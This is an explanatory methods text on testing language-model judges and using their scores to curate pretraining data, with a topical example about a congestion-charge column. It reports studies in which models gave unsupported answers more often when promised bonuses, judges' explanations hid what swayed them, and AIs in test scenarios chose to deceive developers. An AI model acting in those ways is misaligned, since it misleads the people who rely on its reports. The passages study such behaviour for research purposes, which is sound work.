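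Comparisons also need a balanced panel, with both supporters and opponents of the charge rating each pair. When one column is for the charge and the other is against it, each group may choose the other side's column as the more insulting.

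## Using a language model as the judge

A language model can apply a rubric to far more documents than a human panel could read. But two models given the same instructions can disagree about most of the documents, and a model's score can change when only the file's name changes. Researchers therefore need to test a model before they rely on its scores.

### A judging run, step by step

The judge needs the same rubric and reference sheet as human raters, and a copy of the document that doesn't name the author or the outlet.

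1. **Identify the question and the genre.** The judge writes down the question at issue, the author's position and the kind of document this appears to be. A person can check this line first.
2. **List the views.** The judge lists each view in the text that conflicts with the author's, and records whom the author attributes it to.
3. **Quote the passages.** For each of these views, and for each objection on the reference sheet, the judge copies the passage that states it and the passage that answers it, or writes "none".
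4. **Check the quotations.** An ordinary search program looks for each quotation in the document and rejects any that it can't find.
5. **Score each item.** The judge makes each score in a separate request, and writes a short comparison with the rubric before giving a number.
6. **Allow for no score.** The judge answers "not applicable" wherever a human rater would leave the score blank, and can still answer "cannot tell" for faithfulness.

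Some models answer even when the text doesn't contain the answer. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three models short texts about people with the same names as celebrities. One read, "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden." The models had to label the person's occupation from the text alone, or answer "cannot determine". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation for 17% of the names. The rate rose to 29% when the researchers promised it a bonus for every definite answer, and to 26% when they threatened to remove inaccurate annotators.

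Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported labels were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would not have shown that they were unsupported. A judge model that has learned the arguments about congestion charges could similarly credit a column with an objection it never mentions. The prompt should therefore treat "not applicable" as an ordinary answer and shouldn't reward definite scores.

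### What quotations and separate scores reveal

Suppose the judge gives the congestion-charge column a 2 for mentioning low-paid workers, but the column never mentions them. Nobody could see the mistake from an overall fairness mark of 6 out of 10. If the judge has to quote its evidence, it might copy the sentence about poisoning children, and a reader would see at once that the sentence isn't about pay. If the judge makes up a quotation, the search program will reject it.

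Quotations help less when the judge misses an objection, because a score of 0 comes with no passage to check. For documents that scored 0, researchers can read a sample in full or search for words such as "low-paid" and "shift".

Scoring each quality in a separate request reduces the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a text influences the specific scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score student essays and found that separate requests halved the effect. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a judge's verdict on one item depends on which other items it is scoring at the same time. For example, a judge that has just given the column a 1 for its straw man might also mark down the fair passage on shops.

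A judge's explanation can also leave out what influenced its score. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and ranked answers from an unknown source last, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the labels. Explanations are therefore a poor way to detect this kind of bias, and researchers have to change the label and see whether the score changes.

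### Four judges and two encyclopedias

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) collected both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of government from 145 countries. Four language models rated each article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favor", with "fully neutral" in the middle.

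| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | All articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.7% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| Grok 4 | 70.0% | 65.6% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 86.7% | 79.2% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.7% | 84.1% | 86.9% |

All four judges chose the same label for only 24% of the articles. Their labels were within one point of each other for 88%, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because "fully neutral" is only one point from a mild bias in either direction. Judging from its average scores, Claude called only about 8% of articles strongly biased. A program that always answered "fully neutral" would therefore have been within one point of Claude on about 92% of them.

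We can't determine from the panel's judgments how many of the articles are biased. DeepSeek judged 13% of them biased, and Claude judged 75%. The average across the four judges is 34%, but that figure depends on which models are on the panel. Replacing DeepSeek with a second judge as strict as Claude would raise the average to 50%.

The comparison between the encyclopedias is more reliable. All four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, which Grok wrote. But the size of the gap depends on the judge. On a bias scale from 0 to 2, the gap was 0.04 points with Grok as the judge and 0.24 with Claude.

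Judges can also agree because they share a fault. The prompt's definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's policy, so Vlahos and colleagues repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles without that definition, and 86% of the labels stayed the same. But most commercial models have trained on Wikipedia and may have learned to treat its style as neutral whatever the prompt says. Earlier studies also found that Grokipedia's articles were much longer, which gives a judge more passages to object to. Vlahos and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with those of human readers.

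They also found that politicians from parties further to the economic right got more favourable ratings in Grokipedia, but there was no significant link in Wikipedia. Neither length nor a shared political lean easily explains this difference. Judges that rated fair treatment of right-wing politicians as favouritism would probably have done so in both encyclopedias.

The result concerns two large collections, and the same panel would be less reliable for ranking two individual articles. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.36 to 0.62 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

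### Strict and lenient judges

Sunkavalli found that language models can agree on which essays are best and still give very different scores. On practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, all 12 judges' scores correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points out of 1,000. Replacing a model with a newer version from the same family could shift the average score by as much as 133 points. A researcher who changed models halfway through a study of newspapers could mistake the shift in scores for a change in the newspapers.

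Averaging repeated scores makes them more stable but doesn't change how strict the judge is. It works better to have people score a set of anchor texts, run the judge on the same texts, and correct the judge's scores for the difference. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 anchor essays were enough to remove most of the error this method can correct. Rescoring 20 anchor essays after each change in the judge's version caught four of the five shifts in scoring.

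This correction doesn't settle disagreements about particular texts, which can matter even when overall agreement is high. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two judges gave the same label to 94% of 27,828 chatbot answers. But on pizza, a control topic, one chatbot was recorded as refusing to take a position in 90% of its answers when the two judges were used together and 18% when one of them was used alone. The judges differed on whether a joke counted as giving a view. Someone scoring columns should check agreement for each topic and each rubric item, because one unclear rule can change a result.

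### When a balanced text scores as left-wing

A judge may also be stricter with one side than the other. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, tested this before using three models to score chatbots' political role-play. They gave the judges a left-leaning text, a right-leaning text and a balanced one. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the average scores were:

| Control text | Average score |
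|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +50.1 |
| Balanced | +15.5 |
| Right-leaning | −62.3 |

The judges could tell the texts apart, but they scored the balanced text left of centre. They agreed closely on that score, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, so adding similar judges would not have revealed the problem.

The scoring formula, rather than the models' own politics, may be the cause. The judges scored ten traits from 0 to 20, and the formula combined them into the overall score. It counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing trait and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one, but a balanced text is likely to be high on nuance and low on certainty. If such a text scored 18 for nuance and 2 for certainty, and the other eight traits cancelled out, the formula would give it +15. An impartial judge could therefore have produced almost the same result.

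Subtracting 15.5 from every score would put the balanced text at zero, but the left-leaning text would then score +34.6 and the right-leaning one −77.8. One text of each kind isn't enough to tell whether the judges give more extreme scores to right-wing writing or the right-leaning text was itself more extreme.

### Four tests for a judge

**Swapping the sides** tests whether a judge favours one of them. If two texts differ only in which side they favour, they should get the same score. A researcher could write a mirror image of the congestion-charge column, with six arguments against the charge, one fairly stated argument for it and a straw man such as "supporters think the council has a right to starve shopkeepers". A judge that gives the original a 1 for faithfulness should give the mirror image a 1 too. But real arguments are hard to match, because the case against the charge may be stronger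 or weaker than the case for it.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) avoids this by changing only names. It tests chatbots, but the method would also work for a judge. Each scenario describes one country attacking another, and a second version swaps the countries. Some pairs are rivals, such as Russia and Ukraine, while the control pairs are fictional or have no recent conflict. All seven chatbots treated the rivals less evenly than the control pairs, by 0.5 to 2.1 points on a 15-point scale.

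The control pairs matter because a language model's answers shift slightly with almost any change to the prompt. Even rewording the opening sentence of a prompt produced noticeable differences, and exchanging the countries increased those differences by 1.24 points. To test a judge, a researcher could exchange the party names in a news report, do the same with invented parties, and compare the two changes in score. When a judge compares two texts side by side, it should also be given them in both orders, as in Poli-Bias.

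**Hiding names and outlets from the judge keeps them from affecting its scores.** In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three recent models to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename that the model saw. Typical effects were 0.1 to 0.2 points, but for one document, two filenames produced average scores 0.85 points apart. Gemini 4 Argon rated one document 0.24 points higher when the filename gave its source as "Chen" instead of "Sergey", and another 0.35 points lower. Because effects like these can cancel out, a researcher who looks only at the average may conclude that names don't matter.

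Names can also make judges disagree. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 ratings of statements on social and political topics. The four models they tested agreed closely when the prompt gave no source, but much less when it named one. By contrast, hiding the countries from the judges in Poli-Bias changed scores only slightly. Hiding names is still an easy precaution, as long as the text still shows who the opponents are. For the column, "a drivers' group" works better than "[ORGANISATION]", because the judge has to compare the restatement with what drivers' groups say.

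It helps to mix unmarked control texts of known balance into the batch. A useful set includes several balanced texts, several that lean each way, and some with one planted fault, such as a straw man in an otherwise fair column. If the judge lowers every score on a text with one planted fault, the halo effect is probably the cause.

A panel of judge models from different developers guards against a judge's preference for its own model family, and shows which results depend on one model. Popov found signs of this preference in texts that models had written, but no consistent preference in texts that a person had written.

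Even a mixed panel can be unreliable about small differences. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) used three judges to measure how far chatbots move towards a user's politics. When the user's politics were unknown, the judges' ratings of the chatbots' leanings correlated at 0.91 or higher. But their estimates of how far an answer moved after the user gave an identity and an opinion correlated at only 0.38 to 0.76. A similar panel could therefore be good at separating fair columns from unfair ones but poor at judging whether an edit made a column fairer.

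### Padding, hedges and old knowledge

Language models often judge longer texts more favorably, and *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to reason step by step still have biases of this kind. To check for length bias, a researcher can add 200 words on the history of road tolls to the congestion-charge column. The column's scores for presence, faithfulness and answer should stay the same, because the history doesn't state or answer any objection.

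Hedging phrases such as "Admittedly, some people will disagree" can mislead a language model judge as well as a simple detector. A blunt column that answers the main objections and a cautious one that mentions none of them would make a useful pair of control texts. If the cautious column scores higher on anything but wording, the judge is scoring tone.

A judge can also be out of date, because its training data end at a particular time. Suppose the city exempted night-shift workers last month. A judge trained before then could mark an accurate report of the exemption as a distortion, or fail to flag a column that says the hospital workers' union is still asking for one. Poli-Bias gives a reason to worry about this, since some chatbots rejected its scenarios, all set in the future, as factually wrong, sometimes for only one of the two countries.

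The remedy is to give the judge a reference sheet that is current as of the document's publication date and instruct it to use nothing else. Wang and Song's results suggest that this can work. When a text contradicted what the models knew about a celebrity, none of them gave the remembered answer under the standard instructions. Problems arose when the text didn't contain the relevant information, so the sheet should include "no statement found" wherever the search found nothing.

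### How the choice of judge can change a conclusion

Researchers often want to compare groups of texts, for example to find out whether opponents of congestion charges use more straw men than supporters. A judge that is accurate overall can still make the comparison wrong if it makes more mistakes on one side's texts.

Suppose each side has 1,000 columns, 200 of which contain a straw man. The judge finds 160 of the 200 in each group. It also wrongly flags 5% of the supporters' other columns and 12% of the opponents'. It therefore reports straw men in 200 of the supporters' columns and 256 of the opponents'. The judge is right about 89% of all the columns, yet the difference would be statistically significant in a standard test (p ≈ 0.003), although the true rate is the same in both groups.

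Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. "Hacking" here means reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets with 18 models and several prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels. They then used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels.

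| Wrong conclusion | How often GPT-4o's labels led to it | Hypotheses for which at least one model and prompt led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a difference that isn't there | 26% | 94% |
| Missing a real difference | 32% | 98% |
| Finding a real difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 68% |

The percentages in the first row are for hypotheses with no real difference, and the others are for hypotheses with a real difference. GPT-4o was therefore wrong about 26% of the time when there was no difference and 36% when there was. Its average error rate, 31%, was the lowest of any model. The smallest models were wrong about half the time.

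The last column of the table shows how easily a dishonest researcher could get a desired result by trying different judges and reporting only one. An honest researcher could bias the result in the same way without noticing, by trying several prompts and keeping the one that gives the "clearest" result.

The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may do better. Larger models made fewer errors, but the gains shrank as size increased. However, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as correct. Labels for fair presentation are often less certain, and MUDD showed that changing the definition of bias can shift models' ratings more than people's.

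The remedies differ in what they achieve:

- **Choose the model and prompt in advance.** Researchers can publish their choices before seeing any results, and then report the results from every combination they planned. This makes deliberate manipulation harder.
- **Use a model that does well on the task.** Picking the best performer on a human-labelled sample lowered the risk by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. Whether the prompt was brief or detailed made very little difference.
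- **Collect human labels.** With only 100 human labels and no model, researchers found a nonexistent difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they added uncorrected model labels. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20%.
- **Correct for the model's errors.** Statistical methods can use a human-labelled sample to estimate and remove the model's bias. They reduced false findings, but could raise the share of real differences that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points.
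- **Distrust borderline results.** Error rates approached 70% when the p-value was close to 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

To compare the two groups of columns, a researcher could choose three models and two prompts in advance and publish all six results. People would also score a random sample from each side without seeing the models' results. If the models flag more straw men in the opponents' columns but the human scores show no difference, the researcher should check whether the models are wrongly flagging fair restatements there.

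## Scoring a web-scale corpus and using the scores

Running a strong language-model judge on billions of web pages would cost too much. Developers of training data usually have a strong model label a sample, then train a much smaller model to reproduce those labels and run it on the whole collection. They already score qualities such as educational value this way, and the same method could score how authors treat opposing views. But the small model gets less information than the judge did, and at this scale even a modest error rate produces a huge number of wrong labels.

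### From a sample to the whole collection

1. **Find the argumentative pages.** Recipes and product listings have no opposing views to present. Even political argument is a small part of the text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classed an average of 5.4% of documents in four pretraining datasets as left- or right-leaning.
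2. **Label a sample.** A strong model applies the full rubric. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, had GPT-4o label 500,000 pages. The developers of *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French models, trained their classifier on the same number of labels from Llama 3.1 70B.
3. **Train a small model on the labels.** CuraWeb's has 300 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
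4. **Validate it by topic and genre.** People rate pages that the small model hasn't seen, and developers check its errors separately for, say, vaccine news and columns about taxes.
5. **Score everything**, applying the standard for each page's genre.

Step 3 makes faithfulness harder to score. The judge compares the page with a reference sheet, but a small model that gets only the page can't, so it would miss plausible distortions.

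Developers could limit the corpus-wide scores to whether a page gives a reason for an opposing view, replies to that reason, or insults opponents, since these can be judged from the page alone. They could instead write reference sheets for a few hundred common disputes and give the small model the matching sheet with each page, but pages about other disputes would then get no faithfulness score.

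Step 4 matters because a classifier's error rate can differ greatly between kinds of pages. In a test on US news, Ceron and colleagues' classifier labelled 14% of neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. In Dolma 3, a large web dataset, it gave either label to only 6% of all documents, so its false-positive rate there can't have been much above 6%. Most neutral web pages probably aren't about politics, which makes them easier to classify.

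### What propella-1 and CuraWeb measure

For propella-1, Idahl and colleagues wrote a rubric of about 8,000 words and had several leading AI models apply it to documents in 57 languages. They used the labels to train three small models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, that score 18 properties.

| Category | Properties |
|---|---|
| Core content | Completeness, share of real content, length, one-sentence description |
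| Classification | Content type, business sector, technical content |
| Quality and value | Writing quality, information density, educational value, reasoning |
| Audience and purpose | Audience level, commercial bias, time-sensitivity |
| Safety | Harmful content, personal information |
| Geography | Region, country |

None of them covers the treatment of opposing views. The closest is commercial bias, whose rubric includes whether a text mentions alternatives or drawbacks, but only as a sign of commercial influence. The congestion-charge column doesn't promote a product, so it could get the best rating. The top level for reasoning describes texts that consider "multiple perspectives or variables". An author could meet that description by analysing traffic, air quality and bus fares without mentioning anyone who disagrees.

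The content types are more useful. One of them, "opinion_editorial", covers persuasive writing with a clear stance, so developers could use the published labels to find opinion pieces without running a new model. They would also need other types, such as news reports and analysis.

On 3,000 test documents, the largest propella-1 model scored 0.779 for agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, and the smallest scored 0.729. These figures are weighted averages of kappa, F1 and the overlap between sets of labels, so 0.779 doesn't mean that 78% of the labels were right. The test included no human ratings, and Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that their models and Gemini may share mistakes, because leading AI models also produced the training labels. A fairness model would have the same weakness, because a small model that copied its judge perfectly would also copy any tendency to be stricter with one side's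 columns.

Li and colleagues score pages from 0 to 3 on nine qualities: writing, coherence, completeness, logicality, safety, knowledge, educational value, practical helpfulness and reasoning. A straw man could lower the logicality score, which penalises fallacies and contradictions, but a column that ignores every objection loses no points for doing so. Logicality is not among the four scores used to reject pages or the four used to choose which pages to sample more often. The sampling scores do include reasoning, whose top level rules out fallacies, so a straw man could still have a small effect on sampling. The model-based filter mostly rejected pages for garbled text, broken sentences and similar problems rather than for the quality of their opinions.

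Small classifiers may also learn the wrong signal. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examines whether filters for educational value reward a style of writing, and warns that malicious actors could exploit a filter's weaknesses to get their material into training data. If a fairness classifier rewarded words like "admittedly", a campaign could add them to all its pages to raise their scores.

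### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose 2% of a million pages contain a straw man. A detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other pages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw man | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| No straw man | 98,000 | 882,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 114,000 | 886,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 14% of the flagged pages contain a straw man. Raising that share to 50% at the same recall would require cutting the detector's false-positive rate from 10% to about 1.6%.

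Filtering for argumentative pages helps because it removes pages, such as recipes, on which any flag would be a false positive. If all 20,000 straw men were on 200,000 argumentative pages, the same error rates would produce 34,000 flags, 47% of them correct. But argumentative pages contain fair refutations, which a detector can easily mistake for straw men. If the false-positive rate on these pages were 30%, precision would fall to 23%.

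A second check can help too. Suppose a strong judge rechecks the 114,000 flagged pages, confirms 90% of the real straw men and wrongly confirms 5% of the rest. That leaves 19,300 pages, of which 14,400 (75%) contain real straw men. The gain could be smaller if the small model learned from the same judge, since the two may make the same mistakes.

Developers who only want to know how common straw men are can correct the total without finding out which flags are wrong:

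true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate) = (0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.02

When the fault is rare, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the measured false-positive rate. If developers measured the rate as 11% when it was 10%, they would estimate that 0.6% of pages contained a straw man, less than a third of the true figure.

Measuring those error rates takes a lot of human work. A random sample of 1,000 pages would contain about 20 straw men, so a measured recall of 80% could be off by 17 or 18 percentage points. People can get a good estimate of precision by checking extra flagged pages. But to estimate recall, they also have to find the straw men the detector missed, and in this example only about one unflagged page in 220 contains one.

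### What it would cost

The largest propella-1 model labels 27 documents a second on one H100 AI processor, or a million in about 10.3 hours. Idahl and colleagues labeled about 500 million documents in roughly three and a half hours using 3,936 older A100 processors.

The table estimates the cost of a fairness project from these speeds. The prices are round-number assumptions: $3 an hour for an H100, $2 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the strong model, and $30 an hour for human raters.

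| Task | Amount of work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model labels 500,000 pages | 7.5 billion tokens, with 14,000 tokens of instructions and about 1,000 of text per page | $15,000 |
| Five people rate 3,000 pages for validation | 2,500 hours, at 10 minutes per rating | $75,000 |
| Small model scores a billion pages | 10,300 processor-hours | $31,000 |

Human validation costs the most here, even though it covers the fewest pages. Asking the strong model for each of the rubric's five scores separately could multiply its cost by up to five, although reusing the same instructions might reduce that. Adding a 1,000-token reference sheet to every page would raise the cost of the last step by about half, because the small model spends most of its time processing input. Scoring only argumentative pages would greatly reduce the cost. If they made up 5% of the collection, the small model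 would score 50 million pages instead of a billion, although finding them would add cost unless suitable labels already exist.

### Long pages and other languages

The propella-1 models accept up to 64,000 tokens, enough for almost any web page, but many small classifiers accept only 512. Suppose a program splits a 3,000-word essay into pieces and scores each one separately. If the essay states the hospital cleaner's objection in its second paragraph and answers it near the end, the first piece gets an answer score of 0, and the last piece replies to an objection it never states. Averaging the scores would mark down an author who dealt with the objection properly.

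Overlapping the pieces helps only if an objection and its reply are close together. A better method is to list the objections and replies in each piece, match them across the whole page and then score the page once. The program should also carry the author's position from each piece to the next, or it may label a long account of the opposing case as the author's own view.

Data-processing programs sometimes cut off the end of a page before anyone scores it. Under the propella-1 rubric, a marker may show where the cut was made, and raters do not count the missing text against the page's completeness. A fairness rubric needs a similar rule, under which raters choose "cannot tell" for any objection that the page might have answered after the cut.

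Performance may also vary by language. English makes up 35% of propella-1's training documents. Spanish, Italian, French, German and Polish make up about 4% each, and every other language less than 1%. Idahl and colleagues warn that their test samples may be too small to show where the labels are less reliable.

They also found that one large web collection had quite different quality profiles in six languages, and recommend separate filtering thresholds for each. For fairness scores, separate thresholds would only hide the problem. If Finnish pages scored lower than German ones, Finnish authors might engage less with their opponents, or the model might not recognise how they introduce an objection. Finding out which would take Finnish-speaking raters, with reference sheets based on what people in Finland argue.

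### Fair documents and a balanced collection

A collection can be balanced even if its documents aren't. Ten columns, five for a congestion charge and five against, could show a language model both cases even if no columnist mentions an objection. Ten fair columns that all support the charge would still make a one-sided collection. Removing every one-sided page could therefore make a collection less balanced, especially if one side's best arguments appear mainly in campaign leaflets and legal briefs.

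But combining one-sided pages from both sides doesn't correct their misrepresentations. If each side attacks a straw man, the collection contains two false accounts. A model trained only on one-sided pages would also see few examples of authors answering an objection.

Ceron and colleagues measured political balance across whole datasets. The pretraining data had 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the post-training data had up to 6.3. The true ratios may be higher, because their classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

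Ceron and colleagues also compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues with models' positions and found an average correlation of 0.88. This doesn't show that the documents caused the models' positions, because nobody changed the data to see whether the models' positions would change too, and each correlation rests on only eight issues. The researchers want developers to document what their data contain, but they don't argue for equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents.

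A biased fairness filter could change the balance of opposing views in a corpus. In the earlier example, a judge flagged 200 of 1,000 columns supporting congestion charges and 256 of 1,000 opposing them, although straw men were equally common on both sides. Removing the flagged columns would leave 800 for and 744 against.

### Removing, resampling or labelling pages

**Removing** low-scoring pages is the simplest use of a score, but it also penalizes mislabeled pages the most. In the example of a million pages, it would discard 98,000 that contain no straw man. Requiring pages to pass several thresholds also removes more than developers might expect. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) kept only pages that scored above the median on factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure, which left 16% of 322 million pages.

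Removal may not be necessary. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a model with a billion parameters got better results from unfiltered web text than from any filtered version, given enough training. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of reaching that point. However, the experiments measured how well the models predicted text, so they don't show whether a model trained on straw men learns to produce them.

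Sampling some pages more often than others is less drastic than filtering, because a mislabeled page becomes rarer or more common but isn't necessarily removed. Li and colleagues gave each page a weight based 60% on its quality and 40% on how different it was from other pages. When they sampled pages uniformly instead, the model did worse on standard tests. A fairness project could use similar weights, but it would also need to check that both sides of each dispute remained, since pages on different topics can share a political position.

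**Attaching the score or a critique** keeps every page and gives the model information about its flaws. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model assess documents for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency. They inserted a quality label from "low" to "high" or a critique of one or two sentences before each document, and trained new models on the combined text. Users of such a model begin with a label or critique that describes good writing, to get text that matches.

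A model trained from scratch with quality labels averaged 48.7% on eight tests of maths, coding and general knowledge, compared with 43.1% without them. In a later experiment, critiques raised the average to 55.7%, compared with 53.1% for labels, although critiques did worse on one of the two maths tests. Labelling only certain maths and code documents, about 15% of the data, worked almost as well as labelling everything. Cui and colleagues found the quality signal noisier on general web pages, where most argumentative writing would be.

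None of their criteria covers opposing views, but a critique of the congestion-charge column could read, "Answers the shopkeepers, misrepresents other opponents and leaves out low-paid workers." With that critique, the model could still learn from the passage on shops. But critiques have to be accurate. If the detector wrongly flagged authors who refute real objections, the model could learn to treat refutation itself as a fault.

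### Adding documents instead of filtering them

Developers can also write new documents that show the behaviour they want. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared this with filtering in an experiment on text about AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them scenarios in which an AI had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

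| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, although the new documents made up only about 1% of the training text and the filter had flagged 9% of the pretraining data. After further training to follow instructions and behave safely, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. It scored about four percentage points lower on tests of general ability. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each row, and the scenarios offered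 just two choices, so the results don't show what the models would do in real use.

The result may not carry over to fair presentation. Tice and colleagues explain the result by proposing that a model acting as an AI assistant draws on what it has read about AIs. Columns about congestion charges don't describe how an AI behaves, so adding fair ones to the training data might teach a model what each side believes without making its own writing fairer.

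No one appears to have published an experiment that pretrains a model on documents scored for how they treat opposing views. Idahl and colleagues haven't yet tested whether filtering with any of their 18 properties improves a model. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) uses neutrality scores, but the scores rate answers to questions and are used after pretraining.

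*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) comes closer. It trains a model on generated articles, each prompted with a label describing its editorial perspective. The model then answers political questions under the label "UNBIASED", to test whether it treats the two sides more evenly than models trained without labels or with shuffled labels. But the labels describe a perspective assigned in advance, so they don't measure whether an author stated and answered the other side's arguments.

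A fairness project could use the same shuffled comparison, training one model on pages with their real fairness scores and another on pages with those scores randomly reassigned. If the first model described opponents no more accurately than the second, the scores would not have helped.
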